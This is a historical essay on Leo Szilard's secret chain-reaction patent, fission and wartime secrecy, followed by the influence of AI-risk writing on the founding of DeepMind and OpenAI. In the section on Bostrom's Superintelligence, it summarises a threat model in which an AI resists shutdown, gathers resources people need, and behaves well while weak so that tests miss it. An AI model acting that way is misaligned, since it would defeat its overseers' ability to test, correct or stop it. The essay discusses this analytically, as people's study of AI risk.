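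The meeting at Woolwich fits this well, since it gave Szilard the sort of audience Wellerstein has in mind, but Szilard's letters fit it less well. He told Singer he preferred not to ask Frederick Lindemann, who ran the Clarendon Laboratory, to approach government institutions for money. In 1936 he described the patents to Cockcroft as a way for disinterested scientists to gain "some measure of influence" over a dangerous development or, if none came, to raise research funds from industry. He wrote similarly to Fermi, as Wellerstein himself mentions on Restricted Data. Szilard would surely have taken government money if the Admiralty had offered it, but he seems to have wanted secrecy for its own sake.

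Szilard thought the subject dangerous. On 21 May 1936 he told Cockcroft that some of his observations might point to the tetraneutron, and that one implication was "rather frightening". He felt it might be better not to publish anything on it, though he was quite likely "taking a rather exaggerated view". Six days later he rewrote the letter and left that passage out. He had also made sure that patents mentioning such particles stayed unpublished, because the references were "either misleading or dangerous".

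Szilard does not mention Wells to Singer or Cockcroft, or in his letter to Rutherford that May. The Hirst letter does name Wells, but it is about industry and does not mention bombs. The letters therefore show that Szilard feared a weapon by 1935, but the evidence linking that fear to the novel comes from what he said 25 years later. As a refugee from Hitler, he had other reasons to be afraid.

The Hirst letter still makes Szilard's later statement easier to believe. It shows that he had a copy of the novel in front of him in March 1934 and knew it well enough to send Hirst to page 42, whereas his recollections alone suggest that he read it in 1932 and did not go back to it. About three months after the letter, he separated the chain reaction from the rest of his patent application in order to hide it. Having looked through a novel about atomic war so recently, he would not have needed much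 prompting to see what his patent might be used for.

These papers survive because Szilard kept them. According to the editorial notes in his *Reminiscences* (1968), he put documents he considered historic into folders marked "History" and sorted them by topic in 1951. He may have chosen letters that suited his story, and he could have reread them before he dictated it. But he could not change what he had written in the 1930s, and those letters are sometimes more accurate than his later account. For example, he correctly dated the novel to 1914 when he wrote to Hirst.

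### Indium

Szilard's search narrowed to one metal, indium, element 49. In January 1935 he was sending a gram of it to Maurice Goldhaber, a young physicist in Cambridge. (Wellerstein tells Grace that Szilard meant to start with iridium, element 77, which looks like a slip for indium.)

Indium seemed promising because neutrons produced more kinds of radioactivity in it than expected. A nucleus that captures a neutron becomes the next heavier isotope. Natural indium has two isotopes, so capture should have produced two radioactive ones, but experiments showed more. One possible reason was that a neutron sometimes knocked another neutron out of the nucleus, leaving a lighter isotope. That would have given Szilard the extra neutron he needed.

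Szilard was still working on the puzzle in 1938, after moving to the United States. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he spent two weeks on indium at Rochester, New York, and found he could explain the results without supposing that neutrons split it. A neutron that hits an indium nucleus can leave it in an excited state that lasts for hours. The nucleus then gives off its extra energy with its own half-life, so it looks like another isotope, but it releases no additional neutron.

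Szilard gave up looking for his element. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that it should withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. A few days earlier, in Berlin, Hahn and Strassmann had found barium in their uranium.

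## Fission and the bomb, 1938–1945

### A patent given up for five weeks

Szilard gave up the patent in a letter of 21 December 1938 but changed his mind five weeks later. In January 1939 he visited Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian friend who taught physics at Princeton, and Wigner told him what Hahn and Strassmann had found. As he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard saw immediately that the two halves of a split uranium nucleus would have too many neutrons for their charge and must emit some. If they emitted enough, uranium was the element he had wanted since 1933. On 26 January he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter. An official replied that nobody had yet acted on the letter, and that the patent would remain secret and in force for its full sixteen years.

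By Szilard's own account, it was in January 1939 that Wells's predictions "appeared suddenly real". In an outline for his memoirs, he wrote that he then said to himself, "H. G. Wells, here we come!" Lanouette places that exclamation in 1933, when Szilard first thought of the chain reaction. If the outline is right, there is even less reason to think that Szilard had Wells in mind at the traffic light.

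Both statements date from about 1960, but a letter from the time gives them some support. On 25 January 1939 Szilard wrote to Lewis Strauss, a New York financier interested in his work, that the discovery of fission might lead to a large-scale production of energy and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs". The discovery revived hopes and fears from 1934 and 1935 that he had nearly abandoned. "Atomic bombs" is Wells's phrase, though after twenty-five years anyone could have used it without thinking of the novel.

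### Ten per cent

Szilard wanted to warn Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the two physicists he thought most likely to see the same possibility. But he caught a chill after going out in the Princeton rain without overshoes, and spent a week or ten days in bed. By the time he recovered, Fermi, who had just emigrated to New York to teach at Columbia, had thought of the chain reaction himself and talked about it at a private meeting in Washington.

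Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that the subject ought to stay secret. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying of pneumonia.

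The story comes from Szilard, who tells it at Fermi's expense, but in his account nobody disputes the ten per cent estimate, only how to act on it. Szilard says that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

By late February Fermi was convinced that natural uranium would not sustain a chain reaction. His doubts were reasonable, since a lump of it on its own will not. Szilard largely agreed and was already looking at uranium-235. On 13 February he told Strauss that separating this rare isotope on a technical scale might take five or ten years, but nine days later he wrote that it did not seem difficult with modern methods. His first estimate was better, since the Americans had enough for one bomb in the summer of 1945.

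### Slow neutrons in, fast neutrons out

Szilard needed radium to find out whether fission released neutrons. When he sought money for it, his wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was. The inventor Benjamin Liebowitz, who was not especially wealthy, asked only how much he needed and wrote a cheque for $2,000, a fifth of the sum that Weizmann had failed to raise in 1934. Szilard rented a gram of radium for $125 a month and had Oxford send a block of beryllium that a German firm had made for him. Columbia gave him the use of a laboratory for three months, and Walter Zinn, a young physicist who had built a suitable detector, joined him.

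The experimenters had to distinguish a few neutrons released by fission from the many they supplied to cause it. Szilard solved this by supplying slow neutrons and looking for fast ones. Gamma rays from radium carry only a little more energy than the 1.67 MeV needed to free a neutron from beryllium, so the neutrons come out with well under 1 MeV, and paraffin wax slows them much further. Neutrons from fission should be fast, so a detector that did not respond to slow neutrons would register only the new ones.

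On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Zinn put 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide near a neutron source, with a helium-filled chamber to detect fast neutrons (*Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, 1939). They could shield the uranium from slow neutrons with a sheet of cadmium, a metal that absorbs them. They counted about 50 pulses a minute without the cadmium and about 5 with it, so the other 45 had to come from the uranium.

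They then estimated how many neutrons each fission released. A second chamber, lined with uranium oxide, showed 45 fissions a minute in a surface layer weighing 0.13 grams. The full 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide, about 18,000 times as much, would therefore undergo some 800,000 fissions a minute. They calculated from the helium chamber's size and position that it would detect roughly one neutron in 35,000, so its 45 pulses a minute meant about 1.6 million neutrons, or two for each fission. They called this a rough estimate, mainly because they did not know exactly how often a fast neutron hits a helium nucleus.

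Szilard wired Strauss that he now put the chance of a chain reaction above 50 per cent. He later wrote that when he saw the neutrons he knew the world was headed for trouble.

Fermi, with Herbert Anderson and H. B. Hanstein, was looking for the same neutrons by a different method. His experiment did not work well at first because his source gave off fast neutrons of its own. It worked well once he borrowed Szilard's source. Szilard had used that kind of source at St Bartholomew's Hospital in 1934, so here his earlier search saved the Columbia physicists some time.

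It probably saved only weeks. In Paris, Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski managed without it. They compared how neutrons spread through solutions with and without a uranium salt, and found that fission released neutrons. *Nature* printed their note on 18 March, two days after the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*.

### The campaign to delay publication

On 2 February, before anyone had detected neutrons from fission, Szilard had written to Joliot that physicists in America, Britain and France might have to stop publishing on the subject. He promised to cable if they reached an agreement. Two days later Fermi wrote to tell Joliot that Columbia was working on uranium, but did not mention secrecy. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart quotes Kowarski's explanation that the French published because no cable came and they supposed Szilard had dropped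 the idea.

The Columbia physicists had meanwhile agreed to hold their papers back. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, had argued for this in Washington against Fermi, who thought publication was basic to science but gave way because he was outvoted. When they heard about the French note, Fermi wanted to publish everything. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the important number, how many neutrons each fission released. If the Americans kept withholding their papers, he said, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because they would know his results and he would not know theirs.

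For a few weeks the effort to withhold fission papers nearly worked. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris to propose that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals hold them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Szilard had proposed much the same arrangement, without the journals, to Lindemann in 1935. In Britain, Blackett and Cockcroft promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work or that fission could make a bomb, but he went along. The editor of the *Physical Review* also cooperated.

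Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported that a group in Washington had found neutrons. Szilard explained that these were a different and harmless kind, which the fragments emit seconds after fission. Joliot cabled back that he had studied the question and would publish.

Weart lists several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he needed discoveries to attract money for nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than bombs. He also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact when, as far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were pressing for it. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, then decided to publish as well. According to Szilard, this was partly because Rabi wrongly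 thought the results had already leaked to Illinois. The papers appeared on 15 April.

A week later *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. It was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. In Britain, G. P. Thomson, who had shown no enthusiasm for Szilard's chain reaction in 1934, warned his government and began experiments.

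### Graphite

Neutrons from fission are fast, but slow ones are much better at splitting uranium-235. A reactor running on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material whose light nuclei slow neutrons without absorbing many. Szilard and Fermi tried water first. *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium* (Anderson, Fermi and Szilard, 1939) reports an experiment comparing a neutron source in a tank of water with and without uranium. Szilard recalls concluding that water and uranium would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a physicist visiting from Cornell, pointed out that water absorbs neutrons too, and that if they used less of it the uranium would absorb more.

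Alone in New York that July, Szilard worked out that graphite, a form of carbon, looked much better, and wrote to Fermi four times in nine days. Fermi replied coolly. He had also thought of carbon, but had done the calculation only for a uniform mixture of carbon and uranium, which is easier to calculate but works less well than lumps of uranium spaced out in graphite. With lumps, neutrons can slow down in the graphite, away from the uranium-238 that would otherwise capture many of them as they slow. Szilard took Fermi's choice of the easiest case as proof that he was not serious, and decided to go to the government without him.

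Szilard drafted the letter to Roosevelt that Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The president responded by appointing a committee on uranium, which met on 21 October. When Szilard asked for about $2,000 for graphite, the army's representative, Colonel Adamson, said that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case the army's budget could perhaps be cut, and Adamson told them they could have their money. They received $6,000 in spring 1940. Szilard says that nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between June 1939 and that spring.

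To hurry the government, Szilard wrote a paper on graphite reactors in February 1940, sent it to the *Physical Review* with a request to delay publication, and let the White House know that he would publish unless it acted. Though he had spent a year begging others not to publish, the threat got him another meeting.

That spring Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram sided with Szilard. German physicists later got a figure that was much too high, so they chose heavy water over graphite and never had enough of it. Weart says that publishing the American figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Even with a reactor, though, Germany would still have been a long way from a bomb.

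In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper suggesting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element that was also fissionable, now known as plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to withhold the paper. In June the *Physical Review* printed a report from Berkeley on the first step of the same process, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then organised a committee to read papers on fission before journals printed them. With France falling, editors who might have refused a year earlier agreed. In March 1946, according to APS News (2024), the editor of the *Physical Review* sent 18 withheld papers for publication, two of them about plutonium.

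### If Szilard had never read Wells

Other physicists were capable of the idea. On 12 December 1935, while Szilard's patent was waiting in the Patent Office, Joliot gave his half of the Nobel lecture he shared with his wife. In the printed text, *Conférence Nobel* (Joliot-Curie, 1935), he predicted that researchers would achieve explosive transmutations, "véritables réactions chimiques à chaînes" (true chemical chain reactions), which would release enormous usable energy if they spread through matter. He warned that if they spread to every element on the planet, the result would be a cataclysm, perhaps like the sudden flaring of a star, and he hoped that researchers would take the necessary precautions.

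In Stockholm, Joliot announced both the idea of a chain reaction and his fear of it. He did not say which particle would carry the chain and had no notion of a critical size, so his account was much less developed than Szilard's patent. The German physicist Fritz Houtermans is said to have raised the possibility in a Berlin lecture as early as 1932, but the evidence is much weaker than a printed text would be.

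Within a few weeks of each other in 1939, three groups then found the neutrons that fission releases. Weart cautions that only Columbia and Paris were doing this kind of experiment, although Fermi and the French both imagined that laboratories everywhere were racing them. Still, the Paris group did not depend on Szilard's neutron source or his patent. Even if he had stayed in biology, physicists would have learned from *Nature* that spring that fission releases neutrons.

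If, without Wells's influence, Szilard had also let the Patent Office publish his specification in 1936, few people would have got far with its ideas about beryllium and pairs of neutrons. After January 1939 a German reader could have taken the formula for critical size from it, but Francis Perrin published a similar calculation in Paris that May.

Wellerstein tells Grace that the patent was not very useful, except that it kept Szilard interested and left him "primed better than any other" to see what fission meant. He is equally sceptical about the approach to Roosevelt, and thinks another part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee without it. He thinks the push for a bomb came from Britain. Nagamiya (2026) recounts in *The Atomic Bomb* that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in March 1940 that a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough, and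 that a British committee under G. P. Thomson reported in mid-1941 that a bomb was feasible with about 11 kilograms. Both figures were too low for a bare sphere. The American committee's chairman did not pass the report on, so an emissary from Britain had to make the case in person to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research.

Nagamiya says that Frisch and Peierls built on ideas first proposed by Szilard, but they cannot have got those ideas from his patent, which was secret. They drew on physics published in 1939, much of it by groups Szilard had tried to stop from publishing. Thomson, too, had started work because of the French paper. The most effective route to the American bomb therefore began with a publication that Szilard opposed, although his plan would have let British laboratories see the manuscripts.

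In 1939 and 1940, Szilard did things that nobody else was doing. He had a scheme for secrecy ready because he had been thinking about one since 1935. Wellerstein calls the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, since it grew into the Manhattan Project's system of control. Szilard also pressed for graphite when Fermi was content to wait. That probably brought the first reactor forward by some months, and with it the production of plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb. The Hiroshima bomb used separated uranium-235 and did not depend on a reactor.

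Szilard's five years of thinking about a chain reaction probably sped up part of the bomb project a little and slowed the Germans by more than that. Wells's influence was smaller still, because Szilard had other reasons besides the novel to keep going.

### Fear of Germany and fear of the bomb

Szilard feared Germany before he saw a use for uranium. On 13 January 1939 he wrote to Lindemann that he had been unable to concentrate on laboratory work since the Munich agreement, which had handed part of Czechoslovakia to Hitler. He gave up his Oxford post in the same letter and did not mention fission. In the letter to Joliot three weeks later, he wrote that bombs would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments".

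The second half of that sentence is enough to explain what Szilard did in 1939. Wigner, Teller and Weisskopf joined the secrecy campaign although they had no patent and no known debt to Wells. "We were very much afraid of the Nazis", Weisskopf told Weart. Szilard's plan to keep the secret among friendly states also departed from Wells, who blamed sovereign states in general.

According to Byers's *Fermi and Szilard* (2002), a German bomb no longer seemed an imminent threat by the winter of 1943–44, and Szilard began to worry about what America would do with its own. In March 1945 he prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt warning that an enemy might smuggle small bombs into American cities by sea and truck and set them off later. This scenario recalls the Balkan king's hidden bombs in Wells's novel. Roosevelt died before he and Szilard could meet.

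In June, fearing an arms race, a committee of Chicago scientists urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Its chairman, James Franck, was a Nobel laureate who shared Szilard's worries. Byers thinks the committee did not know that President Truman's advisers had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Fermi sat on the scientific panel that supported those advisers.

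Bohr and Bush also foresaw an arms race, and no one attributes their foresight to a novel. By 1944 a physicist on the project could come to fear one by thinking about what he was building. In 1934 there was nothing to build, and Wellerstein thinks Szilard was less worried about Germany than he later became. If Wells's novel ever changed what Szilard did, it was probably then, in his efforts to keep the patent secret.

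## AI risk writing and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, 2000–2015

Szilard read one novel and took it for fiction, whereas the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI read books and essays whose writers meant them literally. Some founders also knew the writers, argued with them online and raised money through them. DeepMind and OpenAI were the first well-known companies to pursue artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI that matches people across most intellectual work). DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 and later made ChatGPT.

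### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, was 20 when he set up the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Singularity is the moment when machines become cleverer than people and begin to improve themselves. Yudkowsky wanted to bring it about as fast as possible because he assumed that such an intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it.

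By June 2001 Yudkowsky had seen a difficulty with building AI, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design one that would be benevolent and discussed how its psychology might differ from a human's. But he still meant to go ahead. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that he changed his mind in late 2002, when he worked out what his 1997 AI proposals would really have done. He says that until then he had believed in the danger the way teenagers believe in car accidents, as something that could happen in principle but not to them.

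Yudkowsky argues in the essay that good reasons for taking a risk do not make the risk any smaller. A researcher may be more careful than every rival and still kill everyone. He writes that AGI researchers can easily imagine a headline announcing that someone else got there first, but find it much harder to imagine their own mistake. He concluded that he should not go on until he knew it was safe. He was recalling events from six years earlier, and people tend to tidy their conversion stories, but the 2001 paper does support the first half of his account.

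Yudkowsky had not given up on building AGI, though. In the same essay he says he intends to build one, cannot yet, and is trying to find out what he is missing. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, he said he had never had much hope of making "a random AGI project" safe decades later by handing over some results. So the institute told its readers that AGI would decide the future of humanity and that almost nobody was going about it properly. Some readers would take that as a reason to stay away, but ambitious ones could take it as a reason to work on AGI themselves.

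From 2006 to 2012 the institute also held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, with support from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

### Superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who also wrote on information hazards, made the best-known statement of the argument in *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. By superintelligence he means a mind that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking that matters, a definition Fitch puts to him in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*.

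The book's central argument is that once machines can do AI research, each improvement helps them make the next, so a system might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to react. The first system to do so could gain an advantage that nobody could reverse. A very capable system could pursue almost any final goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good values. Nearly every goal gives a system reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, including resources that people need. A system that understood its position would behave well while it was weak, so tests would not expose it. Its makers would therefore have to get its goals right before it became powerful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a shorter version of the case, which AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* summarises. In his version, the danger comes from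 machines making very good decisions in pursuit of slightly wrong goals, not from their becoming conscious.

Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O the effort going into improving it, and R the difficulty of improving it further. While people do the work, O changes slowly. If the system does most of the work itself, O grows along with I, and as long as R stays constant the growth is exponential.

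Yudkowsky had already drawn a comparison with Fermi's reactor in his 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He noted that the Chicago pile had a multiplication factor of 1.0006 when it first ran, so the reaction needed about 1,155 generations to double. A small share of the neutrons arrive seconds late, which stretches the average generation to about a tenth of a second, and the doubling therefore took around two minutes. Had the factor been one per cent higher, the prompt neutrons could have sustained the chain without the late ones, and the reaction would have doubled in well under a second. Nobody could have judged the speed of the reaction from the years of slow research that preceded it.

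The comparison with a chain reaction holds only if something in AI corresponds to a multiplication factor above 1, which is disputed. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, said in a 2011 interview that self-improvement could be very fast or could be impossible, since each gain in intelligence might require far more computing power than the last. In Bostrom's fraction, the difficulty of improving the system (R) might rise as quickly as the effort applied to improving it (O).

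Like Wells, Bostrom writes a great deal about the stakes and little about how to build the invention. He surveys several routes to superintelligence but gives no design for any of them. Near the end he compares humanity to "small children playing with a bomb", which resembles Holsten's image of handing a nursery a box of loaded revolvers. It is hard to say whether Bostrom had Wells in mind, since by 2014 the atomic bomb was a familiar comparison for anyone writing about a dangerous invention.

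### What Legg and Hassabis had read

Legg, a New Zealander, was working as a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a mostly optimistic forecast of machines overtaking people. He told Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023) that he took from it the idea that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use more of both would therefore become increasingly valuable. He expected it to be possible by the 2020s to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent and has not changed the figure since.

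According to TIME (2023), Legg took his forecast seriously enough to go back to university. He started a doctorate in Lugano in 2003 and defended his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in June 2008. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize. So the book that brought him into AI research was a forecast, and he encountered the warnings when he was already in the field.

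In October 2008 Shane Legg objected to Yudkowsky's plan in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss something important. Solving safety would also take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that did safety first was unlikely to win. Yudkowsky replied that safety could not be bolted on, because only some designs could ever be safe and a researcher had to look among those from the start. He added that Legg would not see what the problem required until he could put his rivals out of his mind. Legg still thought the thing to do was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

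Each man had a point. Researchers have since learnt a good deal about safety by studying working systems, which nobody could have done in 2008. But anyone can argue that cautious people will lose the race, and everyone who acts on that argument adds another competitor.

In 2009, a year before he was running an AGI company, Legg sketched an alternative on his blog. He thought the institute was betting on a single, tightly constrained approach. He preferred something like a venture capital firm for AGI, which would back several teams, drop the ones that failed, and work on making a design safe once one of them made serious progress. That Halloween he gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports that his last slide described how things might go badly wrong within about fifteen years.

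In the 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely human extinction was soon after human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said that nobody had a good estimate. He also thought that more awareness could do harm, because companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

Demis Hassabis, whom Legg met at University College London in 2009, came to AI by another route. He had been a chess prodigy, helped design the video game *Theme Park* as a teenager, and took a doctorate in neuroscience. At an event reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he described AI as a "North Star mission" that he had followed for more than 30 years. His interest would therefore predate 1996, when Yudkowsky was 16 and had not yet founded his institute. Hassabis has also named Iain M. Banks's Culture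 novels as an influence. In those novels, vastly superior machines look after a contented civilisation, which is closer to the last third of *The World Set Free* than to its atomic war.

The evidence about Hassabis is weaker than that about Legg because nearly all of it comes from his own later recollections. But everything he did before 2010 fits those recollections, and no document of the time suggests that a warning drew him to AI. Scientific ambition is enough to explain his interest in the field. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a childhood friend of Hassabis and a former activist.

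### Peter Thiel's money

In 2010 DeepMind needed an investor who took AGI seriously. Most academics considered the subject fringe, and it was hard to raise money for a company with no product and no plan for one. Legg knew that believers in AGI met at the Singularity Summit, which took place that year in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August. Those dates appear in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), a recruiting notice that promised new fellows a part in running the summit.

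According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis has told audiences that, having learnt that Thiel played chess, he opened by asking him why the bishop and the knight are so evenly matched. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million in DeepMind.

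This introduction is separate from any influence on the founders' views. Legg had held his views on AGI for nine years by then and had already rejected Yudkowsky's advice on how to proceed. Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear either. According to LessWrong's *Book review* of the same book, he was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he thought it had become expensive and mainstream.

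If AGI was too fashionable for Thiel by the end of 2012, other investors were presumably ready to consider it. Legg thinks that ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which neural networks made a sudden advance that year, did much to attract investment. The Summit may therefore have brought DeepMind forward by about two years, though without funding during those two years the team might have taken other jobs.

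The warning did lead to money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. In a phone call on 10 May 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed what the institute had achieved, and Tallinn said it was the first group to bring the problem of safe AI to his attention. He later invested in DeepMind. A LessWrong post, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, made him sound like one of its first backers, and he corrected it. His fund had invested only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

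DeepMind had funding troubles before it sold itself to Google in 2014. As a condition of the sale, the founders asked for an ethics board, which their other investors had no obvious reason to want. Legg warned job applicants about the dangers of AI, partly to see how they would react. Lila Ibrahim, later the chief operating officer, told TIME that talking to him had made her worry about her children's future. DeepMind also had difficulty finding people to work on safety. Legg told Patel that the first safety researcher it hired, in about 2013, agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared damaging his career.

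Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for the power of AI systems. Legg said, "I think we have accelerated capabilities", but added that much of it would have happened before long anyway, because good ideas often occur to more than one person. Karenin says roughly the same about Holsten. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Hassabis now worries about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wants regulation that can keep up with them.

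### Musk and Altman before OpenAI

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was an early investor in DeepMind. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Hassabis visited SpaceX in 2012 and pointed out that Mars would be no refuge from a hostile AI, which could follow people there. In a CNBC interview in June 2014, Musk said he had invested to keep an eye on AI, and mentioned the film *The Terminator*. Bostrom's book came out a few weeks later. That August, Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

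Musk was therefore already afraid of AI when he read *Superintelligence*, and the television interview is better evidence of this than his later statements. If Isaacson is right, he got that fear from the founder of an AI company. The book gave him a respectable argument for it, and he became much more outspoken. *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018) quotes Musk's line that AI researchers are "summoning the demon" as an example of especially extreme rhetoric. In January 2015 Musk promised $10 million for AI safety research, the kind of action Bostrom hoped his readers would take.

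In February 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in his essay *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In the second part, about a week later, he asked governments to regulate the technology. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director.

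A document from the time shows that Altman had read and admired Bostrom's book and taken advice from MIRI within a few months of proposing OpenAI. This is stronger evidence than his 2023 remark, mentioned in Farrell's *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Prize.

### "Someone other than Google"

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good to him "for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit to hold the technology for the world and start-up-like pay for the people who built it. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The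 *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* both reproduce the exchange.

The reasoning is that someone will build AGI no matter who abstains, that it matters who does so first, and that it would be bad if Google did. If these premises are true, a person who fears AGI has a reason to build it, and the more he fears it, the stronger that reason looks.

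It leaves out what a new competitor does to the race. Let g be the chance of disaster if Google wins, o the chance if the new laboratory wins, and s the new laboratory's chance of winning. Suppose also that competition makes everyone hurry, which adds d to the risk whoever wins. With the new laboratory the total risk is

(1 − s) × g + s × o + d,

and this is lower than g only if d is less than s × (g − o).

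If, to use invented figures, Google's risk is 20 per cent, the newcomer's is 10 and each is equally likely to win, founding the laboratory helps as long as the hurry adds less than 5 percentage points of risk. If the newcomer has only one chance in ten of winning, that limit falls to 1 point. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told its staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". He meant to rouse them, but a founder who believed this should have worried about how much risk the hurry would add.

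The objection had been published before Altman wrote. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each able to go faster by skimping on safety. In their model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make disaster more likely. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky described developers who fear their rivals more than their own mistakes, and admitted that he used to talk the same way.

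Altman could have replied that the race had already begun, since Google owned DeepMind and was hiring heavily, and that a company with no competitor might also have been careless. That reply is reasonable, though nobody can test it. But the same argument had produced both sides of the race, because Legg had also wanted to make the first powerful AGI safe and had gone to work at the company Altman now wanted to beat.

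### Founding documents

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan. The mission would be to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people held power seemed safest, and safety should be "a first-class requirement". He proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz govern the technology. He now thought it best to wait until the laboratory was under way before releasing a letter on regulation that he and Musk had been planning. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

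In March Altman had publicly called for regulation, but by June he was putting the laboratory first. He may have thought governments would be more likely to listen to him if he had an AI laboratory.

In these emails, Altman and Musk wrote chiefly about a machine that obeyed the wrong people, whereas Bostrom feared one that its makers, whoever they were, could not control. Spreading AI widely is an answer to the danger Altman and Musk described, but it may make Bostrom's worse. A correspondent whose name the published copy omits told Musk so on 2 January 2016 and sent him a link to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, conceded much of the point within the hour. He wrote that if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of computers. He thought OpenAI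 should therefore become less open as it got closer to AGI, but that openness was the right strategy for now, if only "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

Recruitment takes up much of the correspondence. In November Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because the $100 million that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had in mind would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not. But according to the OpenAI post that Fortune (2024) reported, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else.

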